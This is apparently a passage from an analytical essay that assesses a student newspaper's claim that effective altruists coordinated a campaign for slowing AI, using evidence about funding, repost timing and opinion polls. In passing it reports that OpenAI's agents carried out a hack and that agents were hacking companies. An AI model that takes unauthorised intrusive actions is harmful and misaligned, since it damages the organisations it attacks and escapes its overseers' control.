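The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, claims to have found evidence of a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a slowdown. It argues that they exploited the OpenAI incident, the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation. Its evidence concerns funders, early reposts and timing.

Two non-profits, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards, helped to organise the letter. Encode is supported by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports METR and Redwood Research, the two groups that published a 91-page investigation of the OpenAI incident on 26 August. But a few donors pay for much of the work on AI safety, so almost any two groups in the field will have a donor in common, and shared funding does not show that they planned anything together.

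Some links are also weaker than the article suggests. It counts the Roots of Progress Institute, where one of Guidelight's founders used to work, as part of the effective altruist network, though the institute is best known for promoting technological progress. It describes Public First, the group behind several AI safety super PACs, as funded mainly by Anthropic, but Anthropic's two gifts made up at most about 40% of the money the group had raised.

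The best evidence concerns Coxon's post. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three accounts reposted the thread within 15 minutes, including those of Encode's lawyer Nathan Calvin and Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the "AI 2027" scenario. Somebody probably told the reposters that the thread was coming, though they might have seen the interview first. Coxon had clearly arranged his publicity, and some safety advocates probably helped or at least knew about it.

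People who resign in protest often plan how to announce it, and a newspaper needs time to prepare an interview. The reposts don't show that anyone told Coxon to resign or what to write, and they are even weaker evidence about the earlier events. OpenAI's agents carried out the hack, and OpenAI disclosed it. The employees' letter is about the automation of AI research and does not mention the hack. The article also describes the letter as a call to slow AI down, but the signatories asked for the means to slow it down.

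The Stanford Review infers from the timing that the network "manipulated" a cybersecurity incident. But an alarming event can also prompt many people to speak at once without a plan. The article examines the ties of the organisers and investigators, but not those of the 1,300 or so employees who signed. The network's influence also doesn't easily explain why Altman agreed with Amodei, since two directors with close ties to effective altruism had helped to dismiss Altman in 2023.

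The administration's own campaign would look coordinated if judged by timing alone. The Pentagon's post, Michael's interview, Trump's remarks to Huang and Sankar's essay all appeared on 14 September. The first three came from one administration, so some planning would be unsurprising, but the date doesn't prove that Sankar took part. He may have been answering Amodei's essay, as Trump was.

### Public opinion

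Polls taken during the campaign found that most Americans were worried about AI. In a Politico poll cited by Forlini, 63% of Americans thought AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The Standard reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September, 73% worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. These results weaken the claim that only a small minority wants restraint, though people who support a slowdown may not share effective altruists' reasons or accept the drawbacks of a particular law.

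Forlini writes that sentiment against AI seems to have grown since the campaign began. That is evidence that the attacks didn't quickly reassure people, but not that they backfired. The campaign started six days after Coxon's post and two days after Amodei's essay, while news of agents hacking companies was still spreading. The post, the essay or the news could have increased people's fears, and fear might have grown faster without the attacks. None of these polls compared the same people before and after the campaign.

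The attacks could also have damaged the movement without making anyone less afraid of AI. A better test would show the memo's claims to half of a random sample, then ask everyone about effective altruism and the dangers of AI. If the people who saw the claims thought worse of the movement than the rest did but feared AI just as much, the campaign would have hurt effective altruists without doing much to stop regulation.
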